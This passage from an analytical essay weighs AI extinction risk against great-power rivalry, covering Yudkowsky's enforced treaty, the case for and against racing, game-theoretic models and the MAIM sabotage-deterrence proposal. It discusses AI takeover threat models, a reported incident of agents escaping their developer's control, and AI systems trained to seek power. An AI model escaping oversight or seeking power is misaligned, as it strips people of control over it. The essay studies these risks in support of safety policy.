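He answers that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Taxpayers, for example, know they won't be shot if they pay. A ban on superintelligence would work the same way, and he hopes nobody would ever have to use the force behind it.

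Yudkowsky argues that private attacks would not work. If someone ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of the people. He adds that however certain parents are that their child has terminal cancer, they have no reason to kill puppies, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

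The podcast host Liron Shapira debated the issue that month with the AI engineer John Alioto. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), Shapira said that violence was one possible outcome of the proposal, and would happen only if someone broke the treaty. He therefore thought it misleading to describe the whole proposal as a call for violence. Alioto replied that people work in data centres, and that the TIME article made no exception for allies or for countries that never signed. He asked whether the alliance would bomb a data centre under the Kremlin. He also thought that violent language discredits whoever uses it, and advised people who fear AI to imitate the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons by argument, rather than the Weather Underground, which planted bombs.

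Shapira is right that Yudkowsky never called for private violence. But Alioto identifies the weak point in the comparison with law. Taxpayers live under the government that taxes them, and in a democracy they can vote it out. A country that never joined the treaty is not governed by the states that would bomb it and cannot vote their governments out. It could still predict the attack and avoid it by not building the data centre, but many threats that nobody would call lawful are also predictable and avoidable.

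### Would superintelligence kill everyone?

On the first premise, MIRI calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current understanding. In support, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. At the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Others who fear extinction are less sure. A sympathetic *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, amends the book's title to "everyone (probably) dies".

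Kraus (2025) reviewed the same book for the legal site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. One question is how hard alignment would be, meaning giving a superintelligence goals that are safe for people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the hardest kinds of engineering, such as building space probes that nobody can repair after launch. They also point out that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet humans crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and make changes, and that AI systems might help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. They may be right, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is useful for this research and still safe enough to use.

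Even a hostile superintelligence might fail to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, partly because machines could think thousands of times faster than people. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make a takeover harder, and billions of other capable AI agents might stand in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might side with the superintelligence. Whether they would depends largely on how hard alignment is, so the chance of a successful takeover depends partly on that too.

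In the book's main story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. Kraus also thinks that visible harms would alarm the public well before AI became that capable, and that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks, and that methods which work on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one strong enough to, just as tests on Earth may not show whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus sees no good reason to expect such an abrupt change.

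Events in 2026 support both sides. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic had discovered by March that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April it announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. That is more care than Sable's makers took. But after OpenAI's agents got loose, the company gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August the incident turned out to have been much worse than the first announcements implied.

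Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky was too confident when he put a New York Times columnist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 per cent. But Kraus adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### How the odds change the conclusion

Suppose that a strike on an AI project would certainly end the danger from it, and that a nuclear war would kill four billion of the eight billion people alive. If the project has a 95 per cent chance of causing extinction, leaving it alone would kill 7.6 billion people on average, so the strike would save lives on average even if it were certain to start a nuclear war. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the average falls to 800 million deaths, and the strike saves lives on average only if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of starting the war. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, that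 limit falls to 2 per cent.

These limits fall quickly if the strike is less effective. If other developers carried on, and the strike removed only a tenth of a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the highest acceptable chance of war would be about 2 per cent instead of 20.

The risk of extinction also has to be estimated for the particular project that would be attacked. Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies only once someone has built a superintelligence, and most projects that broke the draft treaty's limit might never get that far. If a data centre had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a superintelligence that was 95 per cent likely to kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be just under 1 per cent. Defenders of the treaty can reply that the strike would protect the whole ban, because other countries might stop obeying it if one broke it openly. That is plausible, but the case for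 the strike then depends on guesses about both AI and how other governments would behave.

Critics object that crude sums like these can justify almost any war. Even if the chance of extinction is only 1 per cent, the sum would justify taking a one-in-fifty chance of killing four billion people to prevent it. The result is more extreme if future generations count. If extinction is a hundred times as bad as eight billion deaths, a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs the certainty of a nuclear war from which humanity would recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager fits this version of the argument well.

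The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's own version, which rests on a very high probability of extinction and doesn't depend on counting future generations. It applies more to Scher and colleagues, who argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a worldwide ban. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But reactor safety rules don't themselves risk killing billions, so the comparison is a good argument for inspections and limits on chips but a much weaker one for a missile attack on a nuclear-armed state.

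Yudkowsky could answer that a government unwilling to run any risk of nuclear war would let every nuclear-armed state build whatever AI it liked. This is a serious point, and it supports his position even if AI is not certain to cause extinction. But a strike must also meet the test he applied to private violence, that it has to work. Destroying one country's data centre with a missile while others kept training would kill people and risk nuclear war for only a short delay.

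## The case that falling behind a rival is the greater danger, and the case against racing

Yudkowsky wants every country to stop building more powerful AI. Many people in Washington doubt that China would stop, and they worry more about coming second than about losing control of the technology, because the first state to build AGI may gain lasting power over the others. On this view, an American government that slowed down because of a speculative danger would bring on a familiar one, domination by a hostile state.

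### The case for racing

American officials have asserted that falling behind a rival is the greater danger more often than they have argued for it. In 2024, a congressional commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's own version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

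*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. People who favour racing assume that AGI is possible soon and that some rival is already racing or will be. They also assume that if one state controls AGI and its rivals do not, that state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so every other country's safety will depend on which state it is. On this view, machines that could do nearly all work, including scientific research, would give their owner a large lead in wealth and technology, which it could use to build weapons.

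Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also treated the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to race, because a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to make its systems safe, but would have no time to do so if the race were close.

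Advocates also argue that alignment researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so slowing AI down might also slow the work of making it safe. They add that AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and that delay would postpone those benefits.

The case for racing is strongest if China will go ahead whatever the United States does. American restraint would not then prevent a loss of control, because a Chinese system could escape just as an American one could. If anyone did keep control, restraint would only make it more likely to be the Chinese government.

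### Stokes's report and the talk of bombing

In a CNAS report in August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, considered what the United States should do if it were losing the race to AGI. As well as the exercise on intervening against a Chinese project, the executive summary recommends talking to China about AGI, tracking the resources that go into building it, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, but the summary does not mention bombing.

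The original news story appeared in the South China Morning Post on 4 September, and Wilkins and others followed it. Later accounts often combined Stokes's written and spoken remarks. According to the newspaper, Stokes wrote in the report that the government should consider extreme measures if China made a surprise breakthrough, including strikes on data centres before China reached AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

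Other coverage makes the report sound more cautious. Wilkins quotes Stokes suggesting that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's systems by cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez, quotes Stokes as calling the military option the most dangerous and the most likely to end in war. So Stokes wanted officials to plan for a strike but did not recommend one. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of what China might do with them in the future.

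Stokes and Yudkowsky would accept the risk of war for different reasons. A strike to keep China from getting ahead could leave American projects running, so it would do little to prevent extinction. Such a strike could be worth a risk of nuclear war only if China's lead would otherwise give China lasting dominance, and the CNAS report itself casts doubt on that.

### Whether AGI would bring dominance

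CNAS doubts that a state could always turn AGI into power at an acceptable cost. A state whose AGI designed a better missile would still need the factories, metals and trained crews to build and use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar view, based on the history of earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. If robots that could build those weapons improve slowly, a lead in software may take a long time to matter on the battlefield.

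A decisive advantage is harder to gain over a nuclear-armed rival. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state has such an advantage only if it can reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it can bear. Destroying 95 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, as in the earlier example, would not be enough.

Experts disagree about whether AI could make a nearly perfect strike possible. An OpenAI paper on international security treats the survival of submarines as central to strategic stability, and warns that nobody is prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade". Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debates whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive abilities to more actors. The second outcome would make every state less safe without making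 any of them supreme.

The leader would also need to be far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Big leads are hard to keep because followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Analysts generally put AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level would stop a determined operation by a major state. In *winning arms races*, the blogger Gwern asks what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and have strong reason to hurry, so the winner would gain very little unless it was prepared to stop them.

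An intelligence explosion might give one side a huge lead before anyone could copy or steal its technology. But the winner would have to keep control of systems that were changing faster than people could study them. A machine that could find every hidden submarine and outwit every foreign general would be hard for its own operators to restrain. Anyone who expects AI to deliver world dominance therefore can't easily dismiss loss of control as science fiction, because both forecasts assume AI with much the same abilities. By the same reasoning, anyone who fears an AI takeover should take the danger of one state's dominance seriously.

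Dominance is still possible, but these doubts show that it is as speculative as extinction. The choice between racing and slowing down is therefore between two speculative dangers, and advocates of racing are wrong to describe one of them as known.

### Losing, fighting or losing control

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that racing would bring the dangers of defeat, war and loss of control all at once. Advocates of racing worry about defeat, but racing does not remove that danger, since at most one side can win.

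War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was the stronger side. If both expect to win a war, neither has much reason to give way in a crisis. A secret cyberattack could make this worse by leaving one side weaker than it realised. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a project that looked harmless, but they think war would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

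Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a war to start. The island, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there ends in war. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to an unbeatable lead, they might blockade Taiwan to cut off those companies' chips. American leaders would have more reason to fight for the island because they needed the chips. Neither side would have to believe in superintelligence, since ordinary military and economic uses of AI would be reason enough. A race to prevent Chinese dominance could therefore help cause the kind of known danger that critics of AI risk want governments to focus on.

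The race would also make it harder to keep control of AI. Safety research takes time and skilled people, and a government in a hurry would be short of both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping when it is. This weakens the claim that faster progress in AI would help to make it safe.

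Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work has a similar weakness. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the lead leaves little time for that work. Rendall and colleagues also ask why China would allow the United States to reach superintelligence undisturbed. Even if China did, Washington would still have to persuade Beijing to accept American safety rules, or overthrow a nuclear-armed government without suffering unbearable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

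Rendall and colleagues would prefer the United States to work on safety both on its own and with China, and to share what it learns. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, for much the same reason. But sharing safety methods would solve only part of the problem, because a government willing to share them might still refuse to slow down.

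### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to compare the choices. The illustrative figures below show how good each outcome is for one of the two states. Their order matters more than their sizes.

| Outcome | According to advocates of racing | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
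| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the advocates' figures, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a two-sided race because it is so dangerous, and to racing alone because they doubt it would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

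That is true only in the strict sense that racing no longer does better in every case. On their figures, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A government that could not influence China would therefore have no reason to hold back. Their case depends on American restraint making China less likely to race. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China will hold back if the United States races. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more only if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint above about 47 per cent.

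Whether American restraint could have that effect depends on what China is doing now. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that neither country was truly racing, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese AI developers were not guided by it as Silicon Valley is. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, says that no major power wants to fall behind, but that no country can manage the gravest risks alone.

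Public statements are weak evidence, since a government racing in secret might say the same. But the evidence does weaken the claim that China will inevitably race. If China isn't racing yet, an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could prompt it to start.

### Why a state might race towards disaster

It seems natural to expect that fear of extinction would slow a race down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that it might not. Two states are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or wait. Let V be the value of a safe AGI to the state that deploys it first, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost to each state of a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two outcomes are worth, on average:

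- to the state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- to the state that comes second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe would hurt both states equally, so the term containing D cancels out when a state compares deploying first with coming second. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between those two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

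Suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and the harm from a catastrophe is 100. The thresholds are then 2 and 102. If a safe AGI is worth 50, deploying first brings an average loss of 26, but coming second brings an average loss of 50. Each state therefore hurries to deploy, though neither would lose anything if both refrained. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the upper threshold to 1,002 but leaves the lower one at 2, so the suicide region between them grows and the incentive to race is no weaker.

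Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A state that holds back survives as long as its own weapons deter the enemy, so it loses nothing by waiting. It should attack only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. The threshold is 102 in the example and 1,002 if retaliation would be ten times worse.

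The contrast depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Tan's second state assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy. A government convinced a nuclear attack was coming would be in a similar position, because waiting would no longer keep it safe. Nuclear deterrence works partly because governments usually believe the other side will wait too. Tan recognises that timing matters and cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can agree to hold back before a race begins if they fear a catastrophe enough. If China and the United States are not yet in an all-out race, that model may describe them better than Tan's.

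Tan's model becomes more worrying when each state trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, deploying first has an extra benefit of 10, which is ten times the cost of deployment. The state would deploy just to stop its rival from doing so, even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has argued that the world is safer if their own company is at the front.

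Sharing the benefits would help, but only if the shares were nearly equal. If the second state received a quarter of the value of a safe AGI, the lower threshold would rise only from 2 to 4. The second state would have to receive about 49.5 per cent for both states to wait until deployment was good for the two of them together. So the doubts about decisive advantage may calm a race less than they seem to, because a government that expected to keep some of the benefits after losing could still prefer to go first.

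### Promising not to use the advantage

Tan's two states can only deploy or wait. A real state that was losing could also attack the leader, which gives the leader a reason to reassure it. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider a strategy they call restraint, which means trying to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They argue that this would serve American interests, since a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

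The promise is hard to make believable. One obstacle, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that whatever holds the United States to its word today might not do so once AI had made it far stronger. A fine of a trillion dollars would look small to a country whose economy had grown tenfold, and a country that no longer needed allies might not care about losing their trust. The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely made the promise would eventually leave office, and even the same president might feel differently once dominance was within reach.

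Many familiar ways of showing good faith fail for these reasons. If the United States spent a lot of money to prove its sincerity, China would learn little, because an aggressive US government would willingly spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would fall only on a government that broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the United States might no longer need the chips by then, or it might seize them as it attacked.

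They also discuss ways to make the attack harder. Congress could insist that the president consult it before any first strike. Engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or train AI models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and the United States would also have to prove that it had no secret models without the restriction.

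Patell and Guest concede that such measures would probably not satisfy a rival who was sure that the United States would gain dominance and abuse it. Real governments would be less sure. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that AI could bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance of destruction would be 6 per cent. Measures that halved the chance of abuse would reduce the overall chance to 3 per cent, which might be low enough to keep China from risking a nuclear war. If American dominance were certain, the same measures would still leave a 20 per cent chance of destruction.

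Even a promise that China fully believed would reassure it only about what Americans might choose to do with AI. Chinese leaders who shared Yudkowsky's fears would expect the system to escape American control, so they would want to stop the project whatever its owners intended.

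## Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

A government that doubts its rival's promises, or its rival's ability to control a superintelligence, can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a strategy based on this threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They predict that powerful states will sabotage any project that might give a rival an unbeatable lead. Since sabotage is likely anyway, they argue, governments should make clear what would provoke it, so that nobody starts such a project.

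### From spying to missiles

MAIM targets AI projects that could upset the balance of power. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI agents design the next generation of AI without human researchers. This could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose China is six months behind the United States when American AI research speeds up tenfold. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States will have made as much progress as it would have in five years at the old pace. Running a public chatbot would not count as destabilising.

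A recursion that escaped control would endanger every country. Rivals would have reason to stop one even if nobody expected it to escape, because a developer that kept control might build weapons that made their nuclear forces useless. A Chinese general who thinks AI extinction is science fiction could still fear those weapons. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's premises, but it works only if governments believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. If that belief were wrong, they might attack to prevent an advantage the developer would never have gained.

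The rival would first have to find out about the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this is fairly easy because most AI companies have lax security. The largest data centres also give off so much heat that it would be hard to put them underground, out of reach of missiles.

A state that discovered a recursion could begin by secretly corrupting the training of the new models. If that failed, it could attack the data centre openly, first with malware and then with missiles or drones. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists grimmer possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics across the country.

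Starting with small attacks would give the other side time to back down. Ideally no attack would happen, because leaders who expected to lose a project worth billions of dollars would not begin it. Each country could sabotage the others' projects, so all would have a reason to hold back.

### Keeping data centres vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how, and would revise these red lines as AI changed. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps aided by AI, would check what the computers were doing, so that nobody bombed a data centre that only served consumers.

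Governments would also have to avoid protecting their data centres too well. If one began building a bunker for its computers, others might think it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack before the bunker was finished. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. An AI company would therefore need security good enough to stop terrorists but not good enough to stop the Chinese or American intelligence services, which would be hard to achieve.

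Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until governments could rely on inspections instead of spying and sabotage. They think wary rivals are unlikely to halt voluntarily unless they can detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage could give governments a reason to build the inspection system that a treaty would need.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

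The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The destruction of the attacker's country | The sabotage of the rival's AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Usually clear, because sensors can detect missile launches | Often unclear, because AI improves gradually and partly in secret |
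| Whether waiting is safe | Usually, because enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Perhaps not, because the finished system might prevent any later attack |

The last difference worries strategists most, because a government that waits to see whether its rival has reached superintelligence may lose its chance to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. RAND is a research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy.

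In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. For example, a country under nuclear attack knows whom to retaliate against, but the source of a cyberattack may be hard to trace.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody knows who did it, and that prospect can deter a government. They are right, but they also say that early, limited attacks would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning, because the victim might mistake it for an accident or blame the wrong country, and it wouldn't know whose demands to meet.

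Nuclear weapons also limit what a saboteur can safely do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected China to make that choice, its threat of sabotage would not deter them.

### Whether anyone could see a project coming

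Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would probably misjudge each other's progress. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and be much harder to notice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them.

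Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or that they might miss a new design that put China ahead. More spying could worsen tensions, because information about a rival's progress may also help a country catch up. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to spread false information about its progress.

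Even analysts with good intelligence would raise many false alarms if bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose that five out of a hundred large Chinese projects are such bids, and that American analysts recognise 90% of them but also wrongly suspect 10% of the other ninety-five. The analysts would raise about fourteen alarms, and nine or ten of them would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. But David Abecassis, writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, finds the reliance on inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival to accept inspections, yet without inspections a government may not know which projects to threaten. It could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but the rival would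 probably see that as blackmail.

### Where to draw the line

A red line works best if crossing it is a single, obvious act. But AI research may be automated gradually. If an American company gave its AI agents slightly more of the work each month, China might never see a monthly change large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this approach "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would be recognisable and would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. For example, US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

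This example helps their case less than it seems to. Americans would notice at once if someone blacked out the country, even if they had never agreed how large a blackout would justify retaliation, but a foreign government might not notice a recursion at all.

Abecassis doubts there would be enough time to identify a recursion and respond, because others find it plausible that it would move too fast. Setting an earlier red line would not be simple either. A model that gets better at ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research, and developers can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A line early enough to be safe might therefore forbid many useful models.

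Abecassis would accept that drawback. The essay proposes restricting the factories that make advanced chips, or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because these are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. The threat of sabotage would then prevent countries from building the most advanced AI at all, instead of stopping them at the last moment. This proposal is close to the draft treaty that Abecassis later wrote with Scher and others. The proposal gives up MAIM's promise that AI could keep improving as long as nobody tried to dominate.

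### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might soon notice if someone corrupted it, and could then go back to a saved copy. Malware designed to destroy equipment may also miss most of it. Abecassis cites the Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges but probably reached only about 11 per cent of those it could have hit. AI chips would be harder to destroy this way because different organisations run different kinds, and operators could switch off the power when they noticed the attack.

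Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. In another game, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), players who thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action. These games can show which choices tempt people, but their designers had to guess how well sabotage would work.

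If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter a government that expects a large gain. Suppose a government values success at a hundred times the cost of the project. If all it can lose is the project, it will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 99 per cent chance of stopping it. Now suppose that going ahead would also certainly bring attacks on the country's other assets, with losses worth 49 times the cost of the project. Sabotage with more than a 50 per cent chance of success would then deter the government. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift towards threatening a country's other assets, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

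Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in a 2025 RAND commentary. They argued that a country that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives. They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

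Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose slower methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but slowing a government down is a more modest aim than preventing a bid for dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even successful deterrence would be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous systems without the huge data centres that rivals can watch and attack. Years of delay could still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer. But the standoff might encourage each country to train AI to outmanoeuvre its enemies, and systems trained this way might be more likely to seek power for themselves.

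### Whether fear of sabotage would cause haste

A country that expects an attack on its AI project may try to finish the project before the attack comes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that the first state to reach superintelligence could probably block sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives a state reason to hurry. Its rival would know this and might attack earlier. AI Frontiers describes how the fear could escalate, since each side has a reason to attack first if it believes the other will attack once it gets close to superintelligence.

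RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of the United States and China. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding AI "wonder weapons", the option of striking first, or repeated play makes the situation less stable, even though repetition often helps cooperation in such games. The model therefore supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other, but it doesn't support the hope that the result will be stable.

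Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway. Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might prefer war to being dominated if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Clear warnings and limited sabotage would give it a less drastic option. If a government ignored the warnings and moved its computers into bunkers, others would know it had hostile intentions.

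That last inference is risky. A government that wanted only to protect its companies from attack would build the same bunkers. It might also answer a threat of sabotage with its own threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. Hu Xijin's proposal for Chinese missile strikes on the American mainland follows the same approach.

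In 2025, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described how a mistake could lead to a nuclear crisis. If AI companies learned to block cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles. It might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced AI was training there. A race would also increase the risk of nuclear escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether racing or deterrence would increase it more.

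In December 2025 Delaney estimated how such a confrontation might go if the United States were ahead. Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there was a 60 per cent chance, on Delaney's estimate, that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more.

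But the six-month delay is already part of the second step, so Delaney's figures put the chance of it at 42 per cent. That includes a 17 per cent chance that China attacks, causes the delay and finds that the United States will not back down. These numbers are guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI forecasts apply to them too. They do show that sabotage could slow AI down and still lead to the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

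### RAND's alternatives in 2026

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still treated the dispute over MAIM as open, citing both the proposal and its critics. By then, two of the critics, both at RAND, had moved on to alternatives.

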